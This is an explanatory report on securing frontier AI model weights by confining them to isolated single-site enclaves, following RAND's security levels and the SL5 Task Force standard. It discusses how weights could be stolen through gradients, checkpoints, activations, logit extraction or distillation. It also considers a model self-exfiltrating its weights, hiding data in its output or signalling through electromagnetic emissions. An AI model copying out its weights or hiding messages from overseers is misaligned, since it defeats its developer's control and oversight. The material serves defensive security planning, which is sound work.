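# Confining AI model weights to a single site, and what that does to distributed training

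## What does confining model weights to one site mean, and what is it for?

Confining model weights to one site is a proposed security measure for the most capable AI systems. The developer keeps every machine with direct access to a model's weights on an isolated network inside one physical facility, and installs hardware that limits how fast data can leave that network. The main aim is to stop anyone, including the intelligence services of powerful states, from copying the model. The measure also makes it hard to train one model across several sites, because the machines involved have to exchange very large amounts of data.

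The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A language model turns an input text into an output text through a long chain of arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. Engineers write a fairly short program to carry out this arithmetic, and the program multiplies by the weights. Nearly everything the model can do depends on the weights, so anyone who copies them has the model.

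If a model has one trillion weights (also called parameters) and each takes up 2 bytes, the weights take up 10¹² × 2 = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes. A drive that holds this much fits in a shirt pocket. Real systems are of this order of size. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, cites an estimate that puts the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the terabytes.

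### How developers train and run a model

Training begins with random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step, the machines run the model on a batch of examples from the training data and measure the error in its predictions. They then calculate how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error. These numbers make up the gradient. The simplest update replaces the weights w with w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η is a small step size. Developers repeat some refined version of this update many thousands of times. The gradient contains one number for each weight, so for the example model it also takes up 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per number.

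One AI chip has too little memory for 2 terabytes of weights and would take far too long to train the model. Developers therefore spread the model over a group of chips and run many such groups in parallel, each with a complete copy. Each group computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The K groups then average their gradients, (g₁ + … + g_K)/K, and all apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. In the standard method they do this at every step, which is why the network between the chips matters so much. The machines also periodically save a checkpoint, which contains all the weights and whatever else the training program needs to resume after a failure, so a late checkpoint is about as useful to a thief as the finished model.

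Reinforcement learning usually follows this first phase, which developers call pre-training. The model makes attempts, called rollouts, at tasks such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and a checking program or a second model scores each one. The training machines then adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A machine needs a reasonably recent copy of the weights to produce rollouts, so the training machines send out new weights and receive rollouts and scores back.

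Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests. The machines hold the weights in memory and generate the answer in small pieces of text called tokens, using all or some of the weights for each one. By RAND's rule of thumb, four tokens make about three words, so a 1,000-token reply is about 750 words, or a few kilobytes of text. The model that produces it is 2 terabytes. Confinement relies on this difference in size, because a connection with enough bandwidth for the answers can still have far too little for the model.

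### Why security plans centre on the weights

Nevo and colleagues chose to focus on protecting the weights because they are expensive to produce and a thief can avoid that expense. They cite training costs of a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief needs computing power, estimated in 2024 to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture (the layout of its arithmetic), which it may be possible to infer from the weights. The developer can then no longer monitor or restrict what anyone does with the copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

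Weights are also easier to defend than other information a developer might want to keep secret, because they are bulky and most people who work with a model never need to read them in full. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take off site, and many engineers have to know it.

Even perfect confinement of a model's weights does not protect the techniques used to build it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the theft of such techniques. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved, about every eight months, the computing power a language model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Someone can reveal a technique in conversation, which a limit on network traffic cannot prevent. The recipient would still need chips, data and staff to train a model with it, so stealing weights remains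 the faster way to obtain a model.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each should withstand. The attacker classes are numbered to match, OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for operational capacity. The figures below come from RAND's definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them. They describe one operation against one target, and RAND means them as rough upper bounds.

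| Level | Attackers it should withstand | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
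| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

RAND puts insiders in the third class with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although a disgruntled senior researcher has far less money than a syndicate and far better access. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful of larger operations that they care about most. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the staff behind such an operation as including hackers, saboteurs, surveillance and logistics specialists, and human agents. The article also cites the view of Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, that even a national crash programme in AI would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary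 with its own AI project, such as China.

RAND lists measures for each level, and each list includes those for the levels below it. SL4 adds a hardware-enforced limit on the rate of output. At SL5, RAND calls for a "completely isolated network" for weight storage and for eight independent layers of security, twice as many as at SL4. RAND wanted transfer rules so strict that even people with approved access could not take large amounts of data out of the room. It made an exception for production use, since customers reach a commercial model over the internet.

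Network isolation was part of SL5 from the start, but in 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet achieve SL5. It also judged that nobody using off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Nevo and colleagues thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop, and listed isolated networks for training and research among those to start on early.

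The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how much of this is necessary. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also reports heated debate over limits on output rates, which some experts considered very useful and only a small burden on legitimate work, and others considered ineffective and severely harmful to it. An air gap, the absence of any network connection to the outside, doesn't guarantee security, because digital access to air-gapped networks is one of the 38 attack methods RAND catalogues. The case for strict isolation therefore rests on expert judgment, and the experts disagreed most about the security level where it applies.

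### The SL5 Task Force and its standard

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, set out to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into requirements that a developer could build to. It is a non-profit project hosted by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy organisation. It has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, national security figures, data centre operators and chip suppliers (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). The SL5 Task Force (2026) describes its mission as giving developers the option to reach SL5 in the coming years and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

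The SL5 Task Force released its SL5 Standard for AI Security in March 2026. The text updated on 4 June 2026 is still numbered version 0.1, although the Task Force lists its status as published. The document builds on a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and adds guidance for AI. This first version is deliberately partial and covers measures with long lead times, such as buildings, chips with special security features and the vetting of staff, because a developer that wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029 has to start on these now. The assumed attacker is at RAND's OC5 level, which means around 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion.

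A non-profit cannot oblige anyone to follow its standard, and the task force accepts that private companies may be unable to meet some of the requirements without government help, such as vetting staff against a foreign intelligence service. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to bring American AI systems up to SL5, which implies that they have not yet reached it. Current practice can fall far short of it. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the standard's lead author says that model weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' laptops, though she expects companies to move them back into their data centres.

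### What the one-site rule requires

The standard applies to covered models, which a developer has designated as needing SL5 protection. The developer builds and uses them on an SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network. It may span several facilities joined by encrypted links. The network contains one or more weight enclaves, which are further isolated networks for the covered models and the systems that need direct access to their weights, such as those for training and inference.

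The one-site rule requires each weight enclave to sit in a single physical facility. A developer may set up several enclaves at different facilities, but the enclaves "may not be directly connected via network". Every enclave also has an outbound cap, a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave. A transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, so in practice people carry storage devices between sites under physical protection.

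Under this rule, a model may still exist in more than one place. A developer with facilities in two cities that wants the example model in both may build an enclave in each, write the 2 terabytes of weights to encrypted drives in the first city, carry the drives to the second and load the weights there. Both enclaves can then serve users or run experiments independently. Researchers in the two cities can also send each other code and results over the encrypted links of the SL5 Network, which stay outside the enclaves. The developer may not run a cable between the enclaves and train the model across both as if they were one machine.

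The word "directly" seems to allow two enclaves to exchange modest amounts of data through the wider SL5 Network, as long as the data leaving each enclave stays under its cap. Sending a 2-terabyte gradient at every training step would far exceed a cap meant to stop 2 terabytes of weights from getting out. The task force concedes that the rule has significant implications for training across several locations and lists this as a key open question. It also hasn't settled the value of the cap or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

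The standard's one-site rule goes further than RAND's overview of SL5, which asks for a completely isolated network but does not require it to stay within one facility. RAND did urge developers to gather all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely watched systems, because a forgotten copy with weaker protection defeats the protection of all the others. The one-site rule does not itself require this consolidation, since a developer with twenty enclaves, each within one facility, would comply and still have twenty places to defend.

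### What confinement is meant to prevent

Preventing theft is the rule's main purpose and the one it serves best. The outbound cap is meant to work even when every other defence has failed and nobody has noticed the intruder, because the hardware limits how fast data can leave. The cap only helps if the enclave's legitimate traffic is small. A link for joint training would routinely carry terabytes, and an intruder could send the weights out among the gradients. Even with perfect encryption on the cable, a compromised enclave at one end would expose everything that arrived from the other. Without a link, a break-in at one site cannot spread to another over the network. Spies can still recruit the person who carries the drives, and the rule relies on other controls to address that risk.

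The rule does less against sabotage. An attacker might plant examples in the training data that make the model misbehave on some later cue, or might alter the weights themselves. RAND left attacks on a model's integrity outside its scope, but the task force includes them. Its draft requires outside data to be screened in a separate staging area and allows only approved and signed code to run in an enclave, though the task force acknowledges that reliable detection of malicious training data is an unsolved research problem. Limiting outgoing data doesn't help, because the harm comes from what enters the site. Using a single site helps modestly, because one facility with few entrances is easier to check than a dozen connected ones. However, a developer with only one enclave could lose the use of its model to one successful attack on that building.

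A model that writes and runs code on its developer's machines could itself try to copy its weights to a computer the developer does not control, which researchers call self-exfiltration. The task force names this threat, but version 0.1 does not yet address it specifically. A hard cap on outgoing data should still help, because it works regardless of the sender. But a model differs from other insiders because it is at work in the enclave all the time, and the data that legitimately leaves is largely its own output, in which it might hide other information. The task force also raises the possibility that an advanced model could signal to the outside by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions, and gives this as one reason for shielded racks.

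A separate proposal would confine weights for arms control. If the weights of powerful models stayed in a small number of known places, inspectors could monitor their use and check that the parties to an international agreement were complying. Inspectors would need a limit on the number of locations, or at least a complete list of them, and the one-site rule provides neither. They would also need access, but the SL5 draft bars anyone without the highest internal clearance from the secured areas unless a cleared employee escorts them throughout. Foreign inspectors are close to the kind of visitor this rule is meant to keep out. A facility that served both security and arms control would need a way for inspectors to verify what the machines were doing without getting near the weights.

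## Which AI work needs the weights themselves?

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires developers to run any operation that needs direct access to a covered model's weights inside the weight enclaves. This includes training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability. Everything else runs outside the enclaves, on the wider SL5 Network. Most tasks are easy to sort this way, but the data they produce is harder to deal with because some of it would let a holder rebuild all or part of the model.

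### Work that needs a copy of the weights

Inference does not change the weights, but the chips must work through them one layer (stage of the calculation) after another to produce each token. If the example model uses all its weights for every token, the chips read 2 terabytes from memory on each pass, although one pass can serve many users at once. A modern AI chip reads its own memory at several terabytes per second, and a group of chips shares the load. A network link of 400 gigabits per second carries only 50 gigabytes per second, so fetching the weights from another building would take 2,000 / 50 = 40 seconds per pass. A faster link would shorten the delay but would not improve security, since the chips would still receive the weights and whoever controlled the chips could keep a copy.

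Training reads the weights twice for each batch, first to make predictions and then to calculate the gradient by working backwards through the layers. It then overwrites the weights. Reinforcement learning needs the weights both to produce rollouts and to learn from them. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. It usually changes the weights in the same way, though engineers can instead leave them fixed and train a small add-on.

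Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation. Researchers record the intermediate results of each layer, called activations, and look for patterns that correspond to particular concepts. They may also alter an activation to see how the answer changes, or examine the weights directly. They seldom change the weights, but they handle a lot of data. Suppose the example model has 100 layers and each passes on 25,000 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, the activations for one token take up 5 megabytes, while the token itself is about 4 bytes of text. Activations for 400,000 tokens, or roughly 300,000 words, would fill 2 terabytes, as much as the weights. Researchers therefore have to do most of this analysis inside the enclave.

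### Work that can run outside the enclave

Data preparation (collecting, cleaning and sorting the training text) needs no model or only a small one. The outbound cap does not restrict moving the finished data into the enclave. If the covered model writes some of the training examples, that step is inference and belongs inside the enclave.

Engineers can write training code outside the enclave and try it on a small model. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding environments inside the enclave, so an engineer who finds a fault in a large training run has to correct the code outside and have it tested and signed again.

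Most capability tests need only the model's answers. A test program can send questions and check the answers from outside the site while the model runs inside it. Some tests need the weights themselves, because an evaluator may want to fine-tune the model to find out what a thief could make it do, or inspect its activations for signs that it distinguishes the test from ordinary use.

Thiergart and colleagues drew the boundary with automated AI research particularly in mind. In their design, the covered model runs in the enclave and writes experiments, which run on confined machines with limited privileges in the wider network. Code can run there without first passing full human review, so work moves faster. The covered model can also send out a high-level plan for a less capable model to carry out, which keeps the outgoing data small.

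Lower-risk models, including the small ones that developers train to try out ideas, can stay outside the enclave. Developers designate covered models by capability thresholds, but if a model crosses a threshold partway through training outside the enclave, its weights are already on less protected machines. To avoid this, the developer has to predict a model's abilities before training starts, or train doubtful cases in the enclave from the beginning.

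Some systems may belong inside the enclave even though they never access the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest placing a system there if it exchanges so much data with the model that the traffic would use up the outbound cap. A program that scores millions of rollouts could be one example.

The volumes in the table are for the example model, and the last column follows the draft standard.

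| Work | Reads weights | Changes weights | Volume of output | Place under the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | 2 TB per copy of the weights; 2 TB per gradient | Weight enclave |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, unless it trains an add-on | 2 TB, or a few GB for an add-on | Weight enclave |
| Inference | Yes | No | A few KB per 1,000-token reply | Weight enclave |
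| Mechanistic interpretability | Yes | Seldom | Up to 5 GB of activations per 1,000 tokens; findings are small | Weight enclave |
| Data preparation | No | No | Terabytes, moving into the enclave | SL5 Network, after screening of outside data |
| Writing training code | No | No | Megabytes, moving into the enclave | SL5 Network; testing and signing before use in an enclave |
| Most capability tests | Only through inference | No | A few KB per answer | Test program outside, model inside |
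| Experiments designed by the model | No | No | A few KB per plan or program | Confined machines in the SL5 Network |
| Training lower-risk models | Only their own | Only their own | Outside the enclave's cap | SL5 Network, outside enclaves |

### How much computing each group uses

Developers rarely publish how they divide their computing power. The best recent figures come from the IPO prospectus that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Of this, $2.38 billion (27%) went to serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access took at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion (66%) for training, research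 and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic does not publish the split among these three.

Estimates for other companies suggest that final training runs, which produce the released models, use a small part of research and development compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used press reports to estimate that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, with the last sum spread over several years. It then estimated the cost of the final runs separately and concluded that most of OpenAI's computing that year went to experiments. For MiniMax, a Chinese developer, Epoch AI estimates that final runs took 12.2% of research and development compute in 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The MiniMax estimate excludes the company's Hailuo video models and is close to the ratio for OpenAI.

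If Anthropic's final runs took a similar share, they would account for about $0.7 billion of the $5.93 billion. This is a rough guess, because it applies one company's ratio to another and the $5.93 billion includes internal use. Still, it suggests that a developer could keep much of its computing outside the enclaves if its experiments mostly use lower-risk models, though the published figures do not show whether they do. A company that uses its best model to do research would also need a lot of inference inside the enclave. The SL5 Network would not be used to serve the public, because customers have no connection to it.

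### Why gradients and updates need the same protection as the weights

Suppose one weight starts training at 0.50 and three updates change it by +0.03, −0.01 and +0.02. Its final value is 0.54, and anyone who knows the starting value and the three changes can work this out. The same holds for all one trillion weights at once. If w₀ stands for the starting weights and Δₜ for the update at step t, the weights after T steps are

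w_T = w₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

A thief who has the starting weights and records every update therefore has the finished model. The starting weights may be easy to get. Developers usually generate them with a random-number program, which produces the same numbers whenever it runs with the same code and seed (a short starting value). A thief who has stolen an older checkpoint can use it in place of w₀ and needs only the later updates. The thief can add each update to a running total as it arrives, and so needs to store only the 2-terabyte result.

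Sending gradients instead of finished updates gives no real protection. In the simplest method, the update is −η times the gradient, where η is the learning rate. The widely used Adam method also keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to set the size of each change. A thief with the full series of gradients and the training settings can calculate the same averages. Compressing the traffic doesn't help either, because any message that lets another site update its copy correctly also lets a thief with the same copy do so.

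Each update that a thief fails to record leaves an error in the running total. Many missed updates could make the copy useless, though a thief with enough chips might repair small errors by training the model a little further. A developer can hardly rely on the thief missing updates, because in standard training every group of chips receives the full averaged gradient at each step, and an intruder at any one group could record all of it.

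Gradients can also expose the training data. In a layer that multiplies its input x by a table of weights, the gradient from a single example is a table whose rows are all multiples of x. Someone who sees that gradient can read off the input, apart from its scale. Real training averages the gradients of many examples, which makes individual inputs much harder to separate.

### What checkpoints, adapters and activations reveal

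A checkpoint gives its holder the whole model and the means to continue training it. With Adam, it usually contains a more precise copy of the weights and the two running averages, all three stored at 4 bytes per weight, so a checkpoint of the example model takes up about 12 terabytes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to the weights can also reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them.

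The running averages, called the optimiser state, are less useful without the weights. They indicate the direction and approximate size of the latest update and which weights have been changing most, but not the weights' values. Together with the weights from one step earlier, they are enough to calculate the current weights, so it would make little sense to protect them less strictly than the checkpoint they belong to.

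An adapter is a small add-on that engineers train while leaving the original weights fixed. In a common design, the model replaces a table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are two much thinner tables. If W has 25,000 rows and 25,000 columns, it contains 625 million numbers. With a thickness of 16, B and A together contain 2 × 25,000 × 16 = 800,000 numbers, or about 0.13% as many. At that ratio, an adapter for the whole example model takes up about 2.6 gigabytes, which makes it much easier to smuggle out than the full weights. The adapter contains only the difference between the original and fine-tuned models, so a thief can't run either model with it alone. But a thief who already has the original can add the adapter and get the fine-tuned version exactly. Adapters are therefore fairly harmless only while the original stays secret.

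Someone who records activations in enough detail can calculate the weights themselves. In a step that turns an input x into an output y = Wx, one pair of x and y is not enough to determine W. But a thief who records 25,000 pairs with sufficiently varied inputs can arrange them as the columns of two tables, X and Y, so that Y = WX, and solve for the weights with W = YX⁻¹. Rounding introduces small errors, which more recordings can reduce. The thief would need the activations on both sides of every such step, whereas researchers often record only one set per layer.

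Calculating W in this way does not get around a limit on outgoing data. The 25,000 outputs contain 625 million numbers, exactly as many as the table of weights. No method can recover every weight exactly from recordings that hold less information than the weights. A limit low enough to keep the weights in should therefore also prevent exact reconstruction from activations, although a thief might learn something useful from much less data.

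### What a model's outputs reveal

To pick a token, a model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. It gets the scores z by multiplying the final activation h by a table U, so z = Uh. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens and h has 25,000 numbers, each list of 200,000 scores depends on only those 25,000 numbers. Among slightly more than 25,000 complete lists, only 25,000 will therefore be linearly independent. That number is the model's width, and the lists also reveal U, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used this method to extract the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the company's public interface for less than $20.

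In the example model, U has 25,000 × 200,000 = 5 billion weights, or 0.5% of the total, and this method does not reveal the layers behind it. A complete list of scores is 400 kilobytes per token if each score takes 2 bytes. A developer that sends out only the chosen text prevents the attack and saves bandwidth.

Plain text still allows distillation, in which someone trains a second model to imitate the answers of the first. One billion tokens of answers take up about 4 gigabytes, or 0.2% of the size of the weights, so a cap designed around their 2 terabytes may not stop distillation. The thief also needs chips and usually an existing model to start from, and the new model may be weak on tasks that the collected answers don't cover, but distillation can still copy valuable abilities. Thiergart and colleagues therefore list outputs that someone could use for distillation among the assets that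 need SL5 protection, which is one reason to keep the machines that receive those outputs on a network with no outside connection.

Developers can also reduce how much text leaves the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, combining results, or extracting only the necessary information. They propose this to save bandwidth, but removing the reasoning would probably also make the remaining text less useful for distillation.

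### Can machines compute with encrypted weights?

If chips could compute with weights without being able to read them, a developer would have much less reason to confine those chips to one site. Cryptographers have two main ways of doing this, but both are still far too slow for a model of this size.

Homomorphic encryption allows a machine to add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key. The result is also encrypted, and decrypting it gives the same answer as the calculation on the original numbers. The encryption relies on a small amount of random noise in each number, and this noise grows with every multiplication. After a limited number of multiplications, the machine has to run a computationally intensive procedure to reduce the noise. A language model also uses operations other than addition and multiplication, and these need approximations that take a lot of computation.

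Secure multi-party computation splits each weight into random-looking shares and gives them to separate computers. In a simple version, w = s₁ + s₂, and someone with only one share learns nothing about w. The computers can add numbers on their own, but they have to exchange messages to multiply two secret numbers. Computers at different sites would need a very busy link between them, which the one-site rule forbids. They could instead be in the same building, but then an attacker who takes over the building may get all the shares.

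*PUMA* (Dong et al., 2023) used secure multi-party computation with three servers to run LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, and took about five minutes to produce one token. An ordinary AI chip can produce at least 30 tokens per second with that model, so the slowdown was around 300 seconds × 30 tokens per second = 9,000 times. The example model has about 140 times as many weights as LLaMA-7B. Researchers have since found faster methods, so the 2023 figure is only a rough indication, but even a hundredfold improvement would leave a slowdown of about 90 times. If costs rose in proportion, the $2.38 billion that Anthropic spent on serving customers in half a year would become more than $200 billion. Training would also require calculating gradients and updates under encryption at every step.

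Thiergart and colleagues therefore assume the weights must be readable inside the chip while it runs, and they call for protection against physical tampering there. Chips that shield readable weights from the machine's operator slow the work far less than encrypted computation does. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas of AI security by importance. Confidential computing, which relies on such chips, came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth.

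## How is an isolated facility for model weights built?

An AI chip has to read the weights unencrypted to compute with them, so the weights' security depends on what surrounds the chip. The SL5 design uses a guarded site, a sealed and shielded building, an isolated network and special protections in the chips. Thiergart and colleagues took the building requirements from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) and its technical standards, which set construction rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies keep and discuss highly sensitive material.

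### Site and building

An intruder must first pass ordinary barriers, such as a perimeter fence, a checkpoint at the building entrance and controlled areas inside. These give guards several chances to notice someone before they get near the weights.

These barriers enclose the Red Zones, hardened areas where people and machines may process or store protected information. A Black Zone may be in the same building but has no network path to that information. All hardware on the SL5 Network must be in a Red Zone, and people may use the network only from inside one. If researchers in San Francisco use it to work with a data centre in another state, their office needs the same kind of walls and doors as the data centre.

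The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier. An office partition that stops at a suspended ceiling would not comply, because someone could climb over it. The barrier also has to muffle sound so that nobody outside can follow a conversation inside. The draft prohibits windows unless a safety code requires them. Those windows must not open, and they must block radio waves and the view from outside. Pipes, ducts and power cables may pass through the barrier only if they don't weaken it. A data centre has far more of these openings than an office because its chips need so much power and cooling.

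People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors. The inner door stays locked until the outer one has closed and the person has proved their identity in more than one way. Sensors check that nobody has followed them in. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing equipment are not allowed inside.

Alarm sensors cover the entry points and detect movement inside. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if staff have locked it in government-approved containers before leaving. These categories come from rules for documents. Staff can't lock racks of running chips in such containers, so the 5-minute limit probably applies to a working enclave.

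Five minutes may still be long enough for an intruder to steal the weights. Copying the example model's 2 terabytes in that time would require a speed of 2,000 / 300 ≈ 6.7 gigabytes per second, which a fast solid-state drive can roughly reach. Pulling a drive out of a machine would take even less time. The developer therefore also needs encryption, which makes a removed drive useless without its key, and chips that block attempts to extract their contents.

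Hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Technicians therefore have to come in often with replacement parts, and a spy could tamper with the parts or the machines. The SL5 draft calls for physically inspecting critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

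ICD 705 does not fully fit a private data centre. In the SL5 draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the building, and Thiergart and colleagues question whether this gives as much assurance as government accreditation. They also leave open which parts of ICD 705 apply. A developer that wants only to prevent theft of weights and encryption keys would presumably need fewer parts than one that also wants to prevent sabotage, theft of algorithms and harmful actions by the model itself.

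### Shielding against electromagnetic leakage

Electronic equipment gives off weak radio waves and causes small fluctuations in its power supply, and a spy may be able to use either to work out what the equipment is processing. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study of these leaks and the measures against them. A Red Zone needs radio shielding around its perimeter and dedicated power conditioning, which keeps the fluctuations from reaching the outside supply.

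Encryption keys are more exposed to such leaks than weights are. Suppose a spy could recover 1,000 bits per second from leaked signals. The example model's weights contain 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so collecting them all would take about 500 years. Collecting a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second, and the spy could use it to decrypt a stolen drive.

Systems in a weight enclave that process covered models also need shielded racks, which add a second barrier inside the building. The racks must meet a US National Security Agency specification that requires 100 decibels of attenuation at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which means that only one part in 10¹⁰ of a signal's power gets through. In open air, signal power falls with the square of the distance, so this has about the same effect as moving a receiver 100,000 times further away. Very roughly, a signal that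 a spy could pick up from a kilometre away without the shield would be readable only within a centimetre of the rack.

A rack that needs cables and a lot of cooling is hard to shield, because radio waves leak through the openings. Engineers often cover air vents with a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes, since radio waves fade quickly in a tube much narrower than half their wavelength. At 10 gigahertz the wavelength is 3 centimetres, so each tube has to be well under 1.5 centimetres wide. Optical fibres can pass through similar tubes without carrying radio signals out. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether the racks need the full shielding specification or whether a weaker one would do.

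Cables that carry traffic from a weight enclave out of the Red Zone have to run through a protected distribution system, which consists of hardened conduit and alarms that detect tampering. Intelligence facilities need this only for unencrypted traffic, but the SL5 draft requires it for encrypted traffic too. Such conduit is practical between neighbouring buildings but hardly between cities.

### Does an enclave need its own rack, room or building?

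Thiergart and colleagues leave this question open, and the answer affects how many enclaves a developer can afford.

If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, ten chips can hold the weights of the example model. A single rack could therefore have enough memory to run the model and hold its working data for a research team. If separate racks isolate enclaves well enough, the developer could put several small ones in one hall, perhaps one for inference and one for interpretability research, and have them share guards, power and cooling. If every enclave needs its own building, small enclaves become very expensive, and the developer will probably put all the work in one large enclave.

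But separate buildings are safer. In a shared hall, a technician repairing a less sensitive machine may stand next to the racks that contain the weights. An attack on a shared service such as cooling could also stop every enclave at once. The task force has not yet decided to what extent Red Zones in different places must have separate power, cooling and fire suppression.

A large training run may need more chips than one building can hold. The draft requires protected conduit for enclave traffic between buildings, which suggests that one enclave may extend across a campus. But the draft doesn't make clear how far apart two buildings can be and still count as a single facility. That limit may matter as much for distributed training as the choice between rack, room and building.

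### The network inside the building

The SL5 Network has no outside connection, so anything brought in must pass through a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. If a developer buys a collection of programs to use as training examples, software in the staging area searches the files for poisoned data and for jailbreak attempts, which are inputs meant to get around a model's safety training. Files that pass can move to the internal network. Files that the software flags or fails to process go into quarantine, where people may review all of them or only a sample, depending on how many there are. The developer also records which version of the software checked each file, so that it can rescan old files when detection improves.

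A file on the SL5 Network is still outside the weight enclave. An enclave has a controlled interface to the surrounding network, which lets approved code and requests in and lets answers out under the outbound cap. Thiergart and colleagues describe enclaves as air-gapped, and they are cut off from the internet, but the developer's own researchers can still reach them through the interface. Much of an enclave's security therefore depends on the interface.

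Guo and Tomlinson describe a similar layout for AI data centres in general. They divide the computing environment into a computing zone with the AI chips, a storage zone, an access zone through which users and outside data enter, and a management zone from which administrators control the machines. They note that some high-security data centres may limit how fast data passes through the gateways in both directions. In an SL5 facility, the computing and storage zones for a covered model would be in the enclave, and the controlled interface would be the access zone.

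Their analysis is less useful for the building itself because it leaves the site perimeter, construction, power and cooling to a separate project. It is also a first public draft, and NIST took comments on it until 25 September 2026.

The management zone could undermine the isolation if a developer overlooks it. Servers in these data centres contain a small extra processor, the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart the machine or update its firmware (built-in control software) remotely. It runs independently of the main operating system and usually has its own network. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can use weaknesses in these controllers to take over the server. If administrators could reach an enclave's controllers from outside, they could bypass the controlled interface, so the management network for those machines has to be inside the enclave too.

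Once inside, an intruder may be hard to detect. Ordinary data centre security relies heavily on inspecting traffic entering or leaving, but the chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of data among themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of widely used security standards, found that the networks between these chips have no points where security tools could inspect the traffic. It also found that the standards pay too little attention to checkpoints and rarely recommend enough protection against electromagnetic leaks outside classified settings. The Foundation recommends adapting an established NIST catalogue of controls to AI, as the SL5 draft does. The draft's signed-code rule and encryption between chips limit what an intruder could do with the traffic between chips, which reduces the need to inspect it.

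Connecting separate data centres creates another vulnerability. Guo and Tomlinson point out that the links expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers may intercept or alter traffic. The SL5 draft permits this risk in the wider network, where facilities may communicate over encrypted links, but not in direct links between enclaves.

### What the standard requires of the chips

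An AI accelerator, such as a graphics processor, usually gets its programs and data from an ordinary computer called the host. On a conventional system the host can also read the accelerator's memory, so an attacker who takes over the host could copy the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect the weights even from an attacker with full control of the host.

Each accelerator needs a hardware root of trust, a built-in component that stores its secret keys and checks its software. The manufacturer puts an identity key into the chip, where the host computer cannot read it. When the accelerator starts, it loads only firmware the manufacturer has signed and records a digital fingerprint of what it has loaded.

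Another machine, the verifier, can then check the accelerator through attestation. Typically, the verifier sends the accelerator a random number, which the accelerator signs together with the recorded fingerprints. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software. The random number is new each time, so an attacker can't pass the check by replaying an old reply. The accelerator receives sensitive data only after it passes. Accelerators that work together also have to authenticate each other without relying on their hosts.

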